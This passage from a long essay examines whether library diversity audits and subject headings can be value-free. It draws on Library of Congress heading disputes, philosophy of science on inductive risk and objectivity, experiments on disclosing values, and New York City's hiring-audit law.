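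The council seems more even-handed than the grant reviewers, because its questions could embarrass either side. But the subjects it chooses to study are better evidence of even-handedness than the questions it lists. Its first major report, on the University of Texas at Austin, covers American civics and the great books tradition, which conservative critics often say universities neglect. Studying these subjects is reasonable, but an equally thorough report on whether the university assigns enough authors of colour would be stronger evidence that the council pursues both kinds of question. A client can also ask the council to keep its report confidential, so a university could commission an audit, dislike the result and publish nothing.

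### The senator whom a consultant called liberal

A 2005 dispute also involved correct names and disputed labels. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting distributed federal money to public radio and television stations, and the law required it to promote "objectivity and balance" in programmes on controversial subjects. Its chairman, Kenneth Tomlinson, thought that the current affairs programme *Now with Bill Moyers* leaned left and that this was damaging support for public television. He hired a consultant, Fred Mann, for about $14,000 to monitor this and several other programmes and label their guests' politics.

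Mann labelled one guest, Senator Chuck Hagel of Nebraska, a liberal. Hagel was a Republican with a conservative voting record, but he had criticised the Bush administration's policy in Iraq. The problem was the label, since nobody disputed that Hagel had been a guest. By the equivalent of Syllabus Lens's accuracy measure, his entry would score 100%.

Counting Hagel as a critic of the war would have been fair. A programme that invited only critics of the war would have been unbalanced on that subject, even with equal numbers from each party. But "liberal" describes a person's general politics, and a viewer who heard that most of a programme's guests were liberals would not have thought of Hagel. A rule that treats opponents of the president as liberals would also misclassify conservatives who opposed a Democratic president.

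Tomlinson had a legitimate reason to ask whether the programmes were balanced, since the law required balance. But the corporation's inspector general reported in November 2005 that he had broken the law and the corporation's code of ethics, mainly in his dealings over a conservative programme he wanted on the air and in using political tests for hiring. The inspector general also criticised him for arranging Mann's study without the board's approval. These findings don't show whether Moyers's programme was biased, but they do mean that even a careful count would have had trouble convincing anyone who distrusted Tomlinson.

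A language model could now label every guest on public channels in an afternoon, but the person who wrote its prompt would still have to decide whether a Republican who opposes a Republican president's war counts as a liberal.

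## Can classification be free of values?

Even a more careful consultant, who would not have called Chuck Hagel a liberal, would have needed a list of political labels, a definition of each and a way to settle doubtful cases. Some philosophers argue that moral and political values influence each of these steps, whoever does the sorting. Others think a finding can still be free of values if researchers state it carefully enough.

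### What the ideal allows

The German sociologist Max Weber set out the ideal of value-free research in essays published in 1904 and 1917. He accepted that a researcher's values decide what is worth studying, since nobody can study everything, but he thought the answer should depend only on evidence and logic. In his view, a sound proof in social science should convince even a reader in China who didn't share the European ideals behind the question.

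A librarian who thinks there are too few books about Muslims and a resident who thinks there are too many may both count them. The value-free ideal requires only that they get the same number. This is less demanding than banning value judgements at every stage, which no audit could do because somebody has to decide which groups to count.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson describes the ideal of value-free science more exactly. Any set of observations fits more than one theory, so researchers need extra assumptions, such as a preference for simple theories. Defenders of the ideal allow these assumptions only if they help researchers reach the truth, and exclude social, ethical and political values. They often rely on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's list of accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

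The ideal is also a claim about what is possible in principle. A vendor that hid some of a library's books to sell the library more would violate the ideal, but that wouldn't show that nobody could meet it. Critics therefore have to show that even an honest and careful auditor needs moral or political values to reach an answer.

### Illegal aliens and the Gulf of America

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications including the international list of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argued that every category brings some things into view and leaves others out, and that people who use a system daily stop noticing that anyone chose it. South African officials assigned everyone a race, and that classification determined where a person could live and whom they could marry.

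The philosopher Ian Hacking added that people, unlike rocks, can change in response to how others classify them, which he called a looping effect. For example, multiple personality was a rare diagnosis until the 1970s. As it became better known, patients learned what doctors expected of someone with the condition, more people behaved that way, and doctors revised their descriptions to fit the new patients. By the 1990s there were thousands of cases.

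Publishers and authors can respond to how books are labelled. If a heading gets a book into a vendor's audit, the publisher has a reason to add that heading. A library's score could then rise because publishers had changed their labelling, even if they were publishing the same kinds of books.

The subject headings that audit tools rely on have been politically contested. Until 2021 the Library of Congress used "Illegal aliens" for people living in a country without legal permission. In 2014 students at Dartmouth College came across the heading during research and began a campaign against it, according to Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016). Their group's name mentioned "DREAMers", young people who had come to the United States illegally as children, so some of the objection came from people the heading described, as Hacking would expect.

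In March 2016 the Library of Congress agreed to drop the subject heading "Illegal aliens". It said the phrase "has become pejorative" and that people often misunderstood the word "aliens", according to a statement reproduced in Small Town Immigration's *Library of Congress to Cancel the Subject Heading “Illegal Aliens”* (2016). It planned to replace the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" and revise about 6,900 catalogue records.

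Republicans in Congress objected, and the Library backed down. Congress also passed a law requiring the Library to be more open about how it approves headings. *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) traces a 2017 cataloguing rule to this dispute. Under the rule, cataloguers must "employ neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology", but the manual never defines "neutral".

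The Library replaced the heading in November 2021 with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". Patty Wong, president of the American Library Association, called the old terms "outdated and dehumanizing" in the association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive 'Illegal aliens' Subject Headings* (2021). Daily Kos' *Ted Cruz throws fit over Library of Congress decision* (2021) reports that Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun called the change "politically motivated". A critic quoted in infoDOCKET's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive Illegal Aliens Subject Headings* (2021) blamed "a progressive preference to control language". Some librarians complained that the new wording still included "illegal". A committee of the association had recommended "Undocumented immigrants".

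Probably no phrase would have satisfied everyone. American immigration law uses the word "alien", so defenders of the old heading could say it was simply the legal term. But many of the people it described found it insulting, and a catalogue serves general readers as well as lawyers. "Undocumented" avoids the insult but makes an offence sound like missing paperwork.

The second dispute was over place names. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered the federal government to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and to call Denali, in Alaska, Mount McKinley again. The Library of Congress proposed matching headings in its *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH 2* (2025), dated 13 February, and gave librarians until 18 February to comment. In a letter reproduced on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse, a committee of the American Library Association objected that the changes reflected "political concerns" and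 not the names that authors use. It pointed out that the name Gulf of America was less than a month old, while Gulf of Mexico had been in use for centuries.

The Library of Congress made the changes in March. They affected dozens of related headings, including those for bottlenose dolphin behaviour and Second World War campaigns. A history of German submarines in the Gulf in 1942 now belongs under "America, Gulf of".

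Cruz objected to politics in the catalogue in 2021, and the association's committee did the same in 2025. The cases differ because "noncitizens" was already an established word in 2021, while hardly anyone had used "Gulf of America" before 2025. But established usage wouldn't have settled the 2021 dispute, since "illegal aliens" was established too.

The Library had some defence in 2025, because it generally takes place names from the US Board on Geographic Names. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions* (2026), the board normally considers proposals case by case, but when a president orders a name, the board's role is only to publish it. So the Library could consistently follow its usual practice and still pass on a political decision, which meant the result was not free of values. Private publishers and local libraries don't have to adopt the board's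 names, although many do.

Trump renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America" in August 2026, during a trade dispute with Canada. The following month, the Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2* (2026) proposed the heading "America, Lake" and allowed no comments.

The librarian who runs the Online Books Page, a catalogue of free books, explained on the blog Everybody's Libraries why he would keep "Lake Ontario". He wants headings that readers will search for, that respect the people concerned and that match other libraries' headings. The new name would meet only the third condition, and only if the Library adopted it. His first condition is probably the least political, since anyone can check what readers type into a catalogue. But people may dislike the most common name for them, which is why he needs the second condition.

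Most American libraries get such changes by default, because they import records automatically. Suppose an audit tool put a book under Latine Interest if any of its headings contained the word "Mexico", the same sort of simple rule that would put *What Really Happened in Wuhan* under Asian Interest. It would have counted a study of dolphins in the Gulf of Mexico before March 2025 and stopped counting it once the library's records changed. The library's score would fall because of a presidential order, even though its collection was the same.

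### True on these categories

A defender of Weber can accept all this history, because Weber allowed values to determine the question, and the categories are part of the question. Cruz and the Dartmouth students disagreed about what the heading should be, but they could have agreed that about 6,900 records needed revising. Baker County reported that 15% of its items fell into one or more of Ingram's 11 categories, and a resident who thinks the categories are absurd can still check that figure.

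This is a good reply, but it works only if the number is reported with its categories. If a director tells the board that "15% of our books are diverse" without naming the categories, people who dislike those categories lose their reason to accept the number. The reply also helps less when the scheme has no category for something, because a true count can then be very misleading.

In 2024 a group of cataloguers proposed the heading "White flight", for the movement of white residents out of areas as they became more racially mixed. The Library rejected it, saying that it had no pattern of headings that combined a migration with its social causes, and that starting one, "particularly in this case", would conflict with neutral terminology. Librarians replied that the Library already had "Amenity migration", for people who move somewhere for its pleasant surroundings, and a heading for the Great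 Migration of Black Americans out of the South. The Library didn't change its decision.

The proposal cited Kevin Kruse's *White Flight*, a history of Atlanta. A library could own ten copies, and a search for that heading would still find nothing. That result would be correct under the Library's scheme, just as it was correct in Vinton that no children's book had a heading for heterosexuals.

Bailund and colleagues looked at rejected proposals from 2005 to 2024 and argue that the Library has used neutrality to keep out terms about prejudice and about the lives of minorities. Their examples include "Toxic masculinity", "Gay neighborhoods" and "Missing and murdered Indigenous women". They also found the Library rejecting a heading for butch and femme identities as too narrow, though it has one for keeping Madagascar hissing cockroaches as pets. (It approved a version of the butch and femme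 heading the next year.)

That is good evidence that the Library has applied its rules unevenly, but weaker evidence of how often, because they didn't compare failure rates for proposals on different subjects. The Library also rejected "Dive bars" and "Zombie firms" for their tone, and it has approved changes that reformers wanted, such as "Enslaved persons" in place of "Slaves".

Bailund and colleagues want the Library to judge proposals by equity instead of neutrality. This would at least make the Library's aim clear, but it would also give an argument to any government that has some power over the Library and a different idea of equity.

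Even if choosing categories involves value judgments, a diversity metric can be consistent as long as its categories stay the same between counts. Statements about its results can also be value-free in Weber's limited sense if they name the classification scheme used. Neither property makes the metric even-handed, because an accurate count may still use categories that only one side would have chosen, and the other side can fairly object that it addresses the wrong question.

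### Is "diverse" like "cruel"?

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because it describes and evaluates at the same time. "Wrong" is a thin one, since it condemns an act without describing it in much detail. If "diverse" is thick, a score for diversity will imply approval, however accurately the software counts.

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a thick concept such as "cruel" can't be split into a neutral description, something like "causing great suffering", and a separate judgement of disapproval. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused great suffering without being cruel, and a person can be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Putnam thought we need to understand what is bad about cruelty to know which acts count, so someone with only the neutral description would pick out the wrong cases.

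Calling a book "diverse" in an audit sometimes requires a judgement about harm, because the vendors have a rule against harmful portrayals. A program that checked only whether a book had a Native American character would include some books that the vendors wanted to leave out.

But in other ways "diverse" seems easier to split into description and attitude than "cruel". Justin Fox disapproved of diversity projects, yet he picked out many of the same subjects as the library vendors, which he shouldn't have been able to do if approval were an essential part of the concept. Both sides probably recognise the same descriptive core, roughly material about groups other than the white, Christian, heterosexual majority, and each adds its own attitude. They would disagree more about borderline cases, such as whether a Middle Eastern cookbook counts, though much of that disagreement may come from vagueness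 rather than values.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claims" for findings that look empirical but contain a term whose definition depends on a value judgement. For example, to test whether long commutes reduce well-being, a researcher must first decide whether well-being consists of feeling cheerful, being satisfied with one's life or something else, which is partly a question about what makes a life good. "Buying from the vendor's list made our collection more diverse" is a mixed claim if "diverse" means that the collection now serves its readers more fairly. *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018) develops the idea and argues that scientists should keep making such claims and be open about the values in them.

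A defender of value-free research would prefer to replace the loaded term "diverse". An auditor could instead report the share of items that have at least one heading from a published list. Anyone could check that figure, whatever they thought of the groups on the list.

But a library runs an audit to learn something like whether all its residents can find books about lives like their own, not to learn about headings. The share of headings helps answer that question only if it is good evidence of what readers can find and the list covers the groups that matter. To argue that the list covers them, the library has to bring back the judgement it had removed from the definition.

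The Library of Congress has made this kind of substitution many times. In 2008 it rejected the heading "Water scarcity" and told cataloguers to keep using "Water-supply", which it said "does not require a judgment" about how much water there is. A reader who wants books about shortages has to look through books about reservoirs and pipes as well, although extra headings such as "Water conservation" may help.

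How useful a substitute measure is depends on the case. Hydrologists commonly call a country water-scarce if it has less than 1,000 cubic metres of renewable fresh water per person per year. The threshold reflects a view of how much water people need, but few people would object to that view, and the measure covers most of what the reader wants to know. A share of headings is a less useful substitute because it is further from the library's question.

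A more neutral term can be less accurate. In 2017 the Library rejected the heading "Genocide denial" because "Genocide" already covered "both the positive and negative aspects" of the topic. That would put a book that documents a genocide under the same heading as a book that claims it never happened. The Library does have a separate heading for "Holocaust denial literature". The word "denial" is not neutral, since it implies that the event happened, but it is accurate here because the evidence shows that the Holocaust did happen.

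*Making Intelligence* (2022) applies the idea of thick concepts to IQ tests and to the benchmarks that researchers use to compare machine-learning systems. As with library audits, the label adds a value judgment to a fairly plain fact, as when somebody calls a score on a set of puzzles intelligence.

Thick concepts don't prevent consistency, because software can apply a loaded definition as regularly as a plain one. They do limit value-freedom. The share of listed headings can be free of values in Weber's sense, but the claim that a library with a higher share is more diverse cannot, if "more diverse" means "better". Even-handedness depends partly on the name of the score. People would argue less about Ingram's label "Muslim Interest" than about a "DEI Analysis", even if both counted the same books.

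### How sure is sure enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments even when everyone agrees about categories and definitions. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision should depend on "how serious a mistake would be". In Johnson's adaptation of one of his examples, a factory should demand much stronger evidence that its buckles are sound if they are for seat belts than if they are for trousers.

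Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. We can work it out exactly for a tool that flags books. Suppose the software gives a book a probability p of belonging to a category. A wrong flag (a false positive) causes a loss c_FP, and missing a book that belongs (a false negative) causes a loss c_FN. A correct decision causes no loss.

- If the tool flags the book, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP.
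- If it doesn't flag the book, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × c_FN.

Flagging is the better choice when the first cost is smaller than the second:

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the tool should flag the book when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If missing a novel that belongs in a category is as bad as wrongly flagging one that doesn't, the threshold for flagging is a probability of 1/2. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold is 1/4. A novel with a 0.4 probability of belonging is therefore flagged in the second case but not the first. Two auditors could have the same evidence about the novel, interpret it the same way and still disagree about whether to flag it.

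This can change the headline score a good deal. Suppose software gives 1,000 of a library's 10,000 titles a probability of 0.9, another 1,000 a probability of 0.4, and the remaining 8,000 a probability of 0.02. If the probabilities are accurate, about 1,460 titles (900 + 400 + 160) belong, or 14.6%.

| How bad is a miss? | Threshold | Titles flagged | Wrong flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as a wrong flag | 0.5 | 1,000 (10%) | 100 | 560 |
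| Three times as bad | 0.25 | 2,000 (20%) | 700 | 160 |

The second auditor's score is twice the first's. Each auditor made the right choice given the costs, and neither score is very close to 14.6%.

How much each kind of error matters depends on what the result is for. A librarian who wants a list of books to consider for a display should use a low threshold, because she will look at the books anyway and can tolerate wrong flags. A director who will read the list out to a hostile board might want a high one. Someone who thinks wrong flags do no harm would set the threshold at zero and flag anything with the slightest chance of belonging. The DOGE staff treated the humanities grants almost this way, though the museums and scholars who lost their money would have considered a wrong flag far more harmful.

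Most library tools match headings instead of calculating probabilities, but their vendors still choose which mistakes to make, even if they don't think of it that way. Suppose 40% of the books with some heading fit the category a vendor has in mind. If the vendor counts every book with that heading, it accepts 60 wrong flags for every 40 correct ones. If it ignores the heading, it misses the 40 that fit, unless another source finds them.

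### Tumours, borderline books and wishful thinking

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that the risk of error affects the evidence as well as the final conclusion. One of her cases was a 1970s study in which scientists fed dioxin, a toxic chemical, to rats and looked for liver tumours. Other experts later re-examined the slides from the study, including a panel in 1990 that the paper industry had sponsored, and they counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and experts had reason to call a doubtful growth a tumour if they worried most about public health, or not to if they worried most about needless regulation.

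A librarian who sorts books by hand also has to decide how to classify a novel whose narrator mentions a Cherokee grandmother once, so checking a sample by hand doesn't avoid the problem.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguished two roles for values. They may play an indirect role, helping to decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not act as evidence themselves. For example, a librarian may count a doubtful book because she doesn't want to overlook one that belongs, but she may not count a book she knows doesn't belong to raise the score. This distinction answers the worry that giving up the value-free ideal means giving up honesty. But in practice, outsiders may find it hard to tell which of the two a librarian has done.

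### Reporting the probability instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. One of his reasons was that a single finding has many uses. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of evidence could suit both.

This reply suits library vendors well, since they sell one set of flags to customers with different needs. A vendor could give the novel a probability of 0.4 and let each library choose its own threshold. A library wouldn't need a threshold for the total, because it could add up the probabilities, as Pipal and colleagues did for Black voters, and get 14.6% in the example above.

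Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists can avoid value judgments by reporting probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.4 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough, which again depends on how serious a mistake would be. Reporting the probability of that probability only repeats the problem.

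Jeffrey's defenders answer that a person who is 40% confident just has that degree of confidence, as a thermometer shows a temperature, and hasn't accepted anything. Critics reply that real scientists don't have such exact degrees of belief and must decide which figure to publish. Johnson notes that software might come closer to the ideal than people do, because it can calculate probabilities from a fixed set of evidence. But she also cites philosophers who think the choices people make while building a model carry the risk of error into its probabilities. In the library case, somebody would have to choose the books used to train the software, and its figure of 0.4 would depend on that choice.

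The philosopher Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) offers a different solution, which is for scientists to hedge their claims. Instead of "the figure is 14.6%", they can say that it probably lies between 11% and 19%, or that the evidence doesn't rule out 20%. A weak enough claim is as certain as the ordinary facts that nobody doubts, so the consequences of error no longer matter and Rudner's regress stops.

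## How can an audit earn trust without claiming neutrality?

If a vendor followed Betz's advice, a library's board might see "probably between 11% and 19%" where it used to see 15%. The range is more honest, but it also shows board members that the old figure could have been wrong. A library that also publishes its category list admits that somebody chose what to count. Experiments have tested how people react to such admissions, but none used a library audit.

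### Objectivity as open criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino argued that objectivity doesn't require anyone to be free of values. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she wrote that scientists rely on assumptions they don't notice, and that people with different assumptions are the most likely to notice them. On her view, the objectivity of a result depends on how well a community exposes it to criticism. Critics need a recognised place to speak and shared standards to appeal to. The community has to change its mind when the criticism is good, and an argument should count the same whoever makes it.

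Vendors' audits do badly on most of this. A resident can speak at a board meeting, but the people who wrote the categories won't be there. Customers of collectionHQ can get a misplaced book removed, which is a real response to criticism, but residents can't. When the company chose partner libraries whose classifications matched its own, it left out the critics Longino would have valued most.

Openness can't settle every dispute, either. More debate might not have helped Vinton's library director and her critics agree on how many books of each kind the library should have, but they could still have agreed on whether it had seven LGBT children's books.

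Heather Douglas, in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), distinguished eight things people mean when they call a result objective. The first column lists her names for them, and the last applies them to a library audit.

| Kind of objectivity | What it requires | Can an audit meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Anyone who follows the procedure gets the same result | Yes, and software makes it easy |
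| Convergent | Different methods lead to the same result | Sometimes, but someone has to try several |
| Concordant | Different observers agree | Yes for clear cases, less often for borderline books |
| Interactive | People discuss their disagreements until they agree | Only if critics take part |
| Detached | Nobody treats a wish as evidence | Yes, but outsiders can't easily check |
| Value-neutral | The result reflects a balanced position among disputed values | Only if both sides accept the categories |
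| Value-free | No values enter the reasoning | Not if the result is about diversity |
| Manipulable | People can reliably use what they found to produce other effects | Hardly, since buying listed books raises the score by definition |

The first kind of objectivity is consistency, and a board may wrongly assume that a consistent audit has the other seven kinds too. Douglas thought that a balanced position is sometimes wrong, for example when the values at one end of the range are racist.

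### Showing the choices

Because OverDrive shares its 500 subject headings with the libraries it audits, a librarian who thinks one heading doesn't belong can remove it and count again. That is the sort of criticism Longino had in mind, but residents can join in only if the library publishes the headings. The headings also don't show why a title is on one of OverDrive's award or staff lists.

Walsh and colleagues recommend that all vendors disclose their criteria and data sources, and they blame competition for vendors' secrecy. Because a single library has little bargaining power, they suggest that library associations and regional groups demand disclosure together. The recommendation is sensible, but they did not test whether disclosure increases trust. Their survey did not compare trust among OverDrive's users with trust among users of the more secretive vendors.

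An audit can also earn trust by using local categories. The librarian who audited books for a growing Bengali community had a question that people in the town could understand and argue about. *A Tale of Two Audits* (Martin, Prichard and Weber, 2025) describes a similar project at a health sciences library, where staff compiled their own list of dermatology titles that covered a range of skin tones and checked which ones the library held. Counting these books is easy to defend to a sceptic, because a doctor has to recognise a rash on any patient. However, neither library can compare its result with anyone else's.

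A library can also measure how often the software is wrong. Suppose the software flags 1,500 of 10,000 titles. Staff check 200 of the flagged titles at random and agree with 170 (85%), which implies that about 1,275 were flagged correctly. They also check 200 of the 8,500 unflagged titles at random and find 10 that should have been flagged (5%), which implies about 425 misses. The corrected total is about 1,700 titles, or 17% of the collection, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Checking 400 titles drawn from the whole collection would give a wider margin, about 3.7 points.

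The library could publish all 400 titles with the staff's decisions. It could also ask one of its critics to sort the same titles, then report how often the critic and the staff agreed. No library seems to have published a check like this on a vendor's audit. It would take a few days of staff time, which libraries buy audits to save.

Reporting several scores is easier for libraries that have already used more than one audit, because they can print the results side by side. The scores would differ for the same reasons the invented library's did, but some conclusions would hold under any reasonable method. Greenlee's claim that LGBTQ books did not dominate Vinton's children's section is one of these, but Baker County's one-point lead over the average probably isn't.

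### Two audits at one university

*A Tale of Two Audits* is mainly about Salisbury University in Maryland, where the library tried two audit methods. In 2021 it audited its leisure collection of 655 titles, partly to find out whether the method would suit its main academic collection. Fourteen staff members used reviews, publishers' descriptions and author interviews to record the identities of each book's main characters under ten headings, such as race, disability and age. They completed 487 titles.

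The method didn't transfer to academic books, because most have no main character. Staff also had trouble with the categories, and could not enter an age for immortal characters in fantasy novels. They had listed "men" and "women" beside "trans men" and "trans women", and realised afterwards that the first two should have been "cis men" and "cis women". They tried to check the results by asking colleagues to classify books they had already read, but staff had read too few of the books.

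When the report was finished, the librarians' main reaction was "So what?" Nobody had decided what share would be diverse enough, or what the library would do if it was too low. They had planned to settle this after seeing the data, but the data didn't help them decide.

For the second project, librarians recorded the authors in a spreadsheet as they ordered new science and technology books during the 2023–24 academic year. Each librarian could select the categories that mattered for a subject. The authors were fairly evenly split between men and women, including in physics, but very few of the books had Black authors. Most of the Asian authors were men based in the United States. These results were specific enough for the librarians to use in choosing the next year's books.

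The second audit was more useful but not more accurate. Librarians relied on web searches, and often on names and photographs, which are poor evidence of race and worse evidence of disability. Martin and colleagues acknowledge these limits and doubt that the spreadsheet would suit an audit of a whole collection. Neither project was meant to convince outsiders, so the comparison shows only that an audit works better when the people running it know how they will use the results.

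Their review of earlier audits suggests that the same is true of benchmarks. They found that none of the academic libraries that had compared themselves with their peers described acting on the result, and they conclude that such comparisons are best for persuading administrators. A library may therefore need one audit for choosing books and another for its board.

### Does admitting values lower credibility?

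Publishing categories and error rates is less controversial than stating why the library wanted the audit. Philosophers disagree about whether experts should make such statements to the public. In *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*, Intemann (2024) describes the philosopher Stephen John's worry that many people wrongly believe good science is free of values, so a scientist who admits to having some will look biased, even if the work is sound.

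Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested this with a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, who studied BPA, a chemical used in plastics. In their first experiment, 494 Americans saw a slide on which Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. On some slides, Spence also declared that either economic growth or public health should be a top national priority. In the second experiment, 482 people saw Spence recommend either more regulation or less. The table shows how a declaration changed trust in Spence on a seven-point scale.

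| Spence's declared priority | Describing the science | Recommending a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −0.89 | −1.05 |
| Public health | −0.46 | −0.27 (could be chance) |

Declaring a priority did not significantly increase any group's trust in Spence, even among participants who shared that priority. Among participants who put public health first, trust fell by 0.92 points when Spence declared the same priority and found that BPA was harmful. When he declared that priority but found no harm, trust fell by 0.19 points, which could be due to chance. Participants seem to have been suspicious when his findings matched his declared priority.

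Some of these groups had fewer than 100 people. *Values disclosures and trust in science* (Hicks and Lobato, 2022) repeated the first experiment with 988. Spence's average rating for trustworthiness was 4.94 with a declaration and 5.05 without one, a difference that chance could explain. Spence's conclusion mattered far more, with average ratings of 5.47 for finding harm and 4.48 for finding none. Spence also scored about 0.6 points higher when described as caring about public health rather than economic growth, whatever the participants' own priorities.

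Hicks and Lobato still found the penalty when they applied their own analysis to Elliott and colleagues' data, so the choice of statistics doesn't explain the disagreement. They suggest that the pandemic may have accustomed Americans to scientists who talk about protecting public health. The penalty may also never have been very large.

Other research weakens John's argument a little. According to *Developing Measures of Public Perceptions of Values in Science*, people who believe science should be value-free are no more or less likely than others to trust science in general. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that researchers who criticised their own work gained credibility, which is encouraging for a library thinking of publishing its error rates. But the same article describes earlier studies in which learning about reforms in psychology, such as more open data, had no effect on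 trust or reduced it.

A diversity audit is a harder case than BPA, which few Americans have strong feelings about. In both experiments with Spence, liberals outnumbered conservatives, and Hicks and Lobato warn that the results may not hold for polarised subjects. Conservatives are most likely to object to a library's stated wish for more books about minorities, and in the studies described earlier they rated algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups as badly as discriminatory ones. So a library that declared this wish would probably lose some credibility with its critics and little with anyone else.

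Audits might win back some trust by publishing unwelcome results. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that 84% of American adults were at least somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information, but 70% thought that scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. A library could announce its categories, benchmark and publication date before it sees any results. A critic would expect a library to hide a figure like Baker County's teen score, nine points above the average.

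### A law that requires disclosure

New York City has tried making disclosure compulsory. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it. The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most often selected group

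If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, uses the term "disparate impact audit" because the law's "bias audit" measures only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

Researchers found only 19 audits that employers had published in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). One reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An applicant who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, has decided that its software is exempt, or doesn't use any. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by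 revenue, had a public audit.

In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective" at enforcing the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. DiNapoli's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department struggled most when employers disclosed nothing, according to DiNapoli's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

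DiNapoli's staff rechecked the same cases the city had reviewed, and a library could check its vendor's work the same way. Publishing a figure doesn't make it reliable if nobody rechecks the cases behind it.

The law's text seems unchanged, but enforcement may be getting stricter. The department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to expect a more aggressive approach. It is too early to know whether employers will publish more audits.

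The city has had trouble with its own disclosures too. Another local law requires city agencies to list the algorithmic tools they use. A review by DiNapoli criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, August 2026). The city replied that its latest list was the longest so far, but the list's length doesn't show how many tools are missing.

### Using an imperfect shield

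When a library is under attack, disclosing who chose its audit's categories, and why, makes the audit more honest but gives critics a reason to dismiss the result. A director who doesn't disclose this may have a better defence, at least until someone asks about it.

Walsh and colleagues criticize the vendors but still think that an audit that looks poor to outsiders can give badly needed help to library workers, some of whom face harassment or the threat of prosecution. The workers' opponents seldom publish error rates, and a librarian who refuses to use an imperfect count leaves the board with only impressions. John would add that correcting people's beliefs about objectivity takes years, while a board may vote on a book next week.

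Intemann replies that people often notice the values anyway. During the pandemic, many people could see that advice on masks and isolation put public health ahead of their income or their children's schooling. Experts who had presented the advice as pure science then looked dishonest as well as biased. She argues that experts need to disclose only the judgements that could change what their audience decides, and that they should rely on values that are widely shared or that people have adopted through a fair democratic process.

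Libraries can earn trust without claiming neutrality more easily than scientists can, because most have a public board and a written collection policy. If the board has voted in public to buy books for groups that the collection neglects, the director can present the audit as a check on that policy. A resident who objects to the aim can then try to change the policy without having to dispute the audit's calculations.

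The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a different objection, drawn from the movement to make algorithms fair. His *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) argues that turning political questions into technical ones makes progress look possible without a political fight, but that "this depoliticization is a mirage". Nobody can determine scientifically how far to correct an inequality. He recalls that the researcher Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that opponents would see many fairness projects as affirmative action in disguise. The government's keyword searches for diversity grants suggest that Barocas had a point.

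Narayanan also thinks a technical check can protect the wrong people. Companies that sell hiring software have gained good publicity from bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether its product picks good employees. A library vendor could benefit similarly from a score that boards accept, since nobody would then ask how accurate the score is.

These objections are strong against the claim that an audit has no politics, but weaker against using its numbers. A director could tell a board that the library used Ingram's 11 categories, that the categories reflect a policy the board adopted, and that 15% of the items fit at least one of them, compared with 14% for Ingram's other customers. With these facts, the director could truthfully answer someone who thinks the library is unlike any other. They won't persuade a resident who thinks all libraries buy too many such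 books, but claiming neutrality wouldn't persuade that resident for long either.

Stating a library's aims openly is harder in a state that restricts diversity programmes, because doing so could end the audit. Some libraries may rename the audit instead. The new name describes a real change if the library also changes what it measures, for example by comparing its books with the local population. If it keeps the same 11 categories under a blander title, anyone who obtains both reports through a public records request can see that only the name changed.
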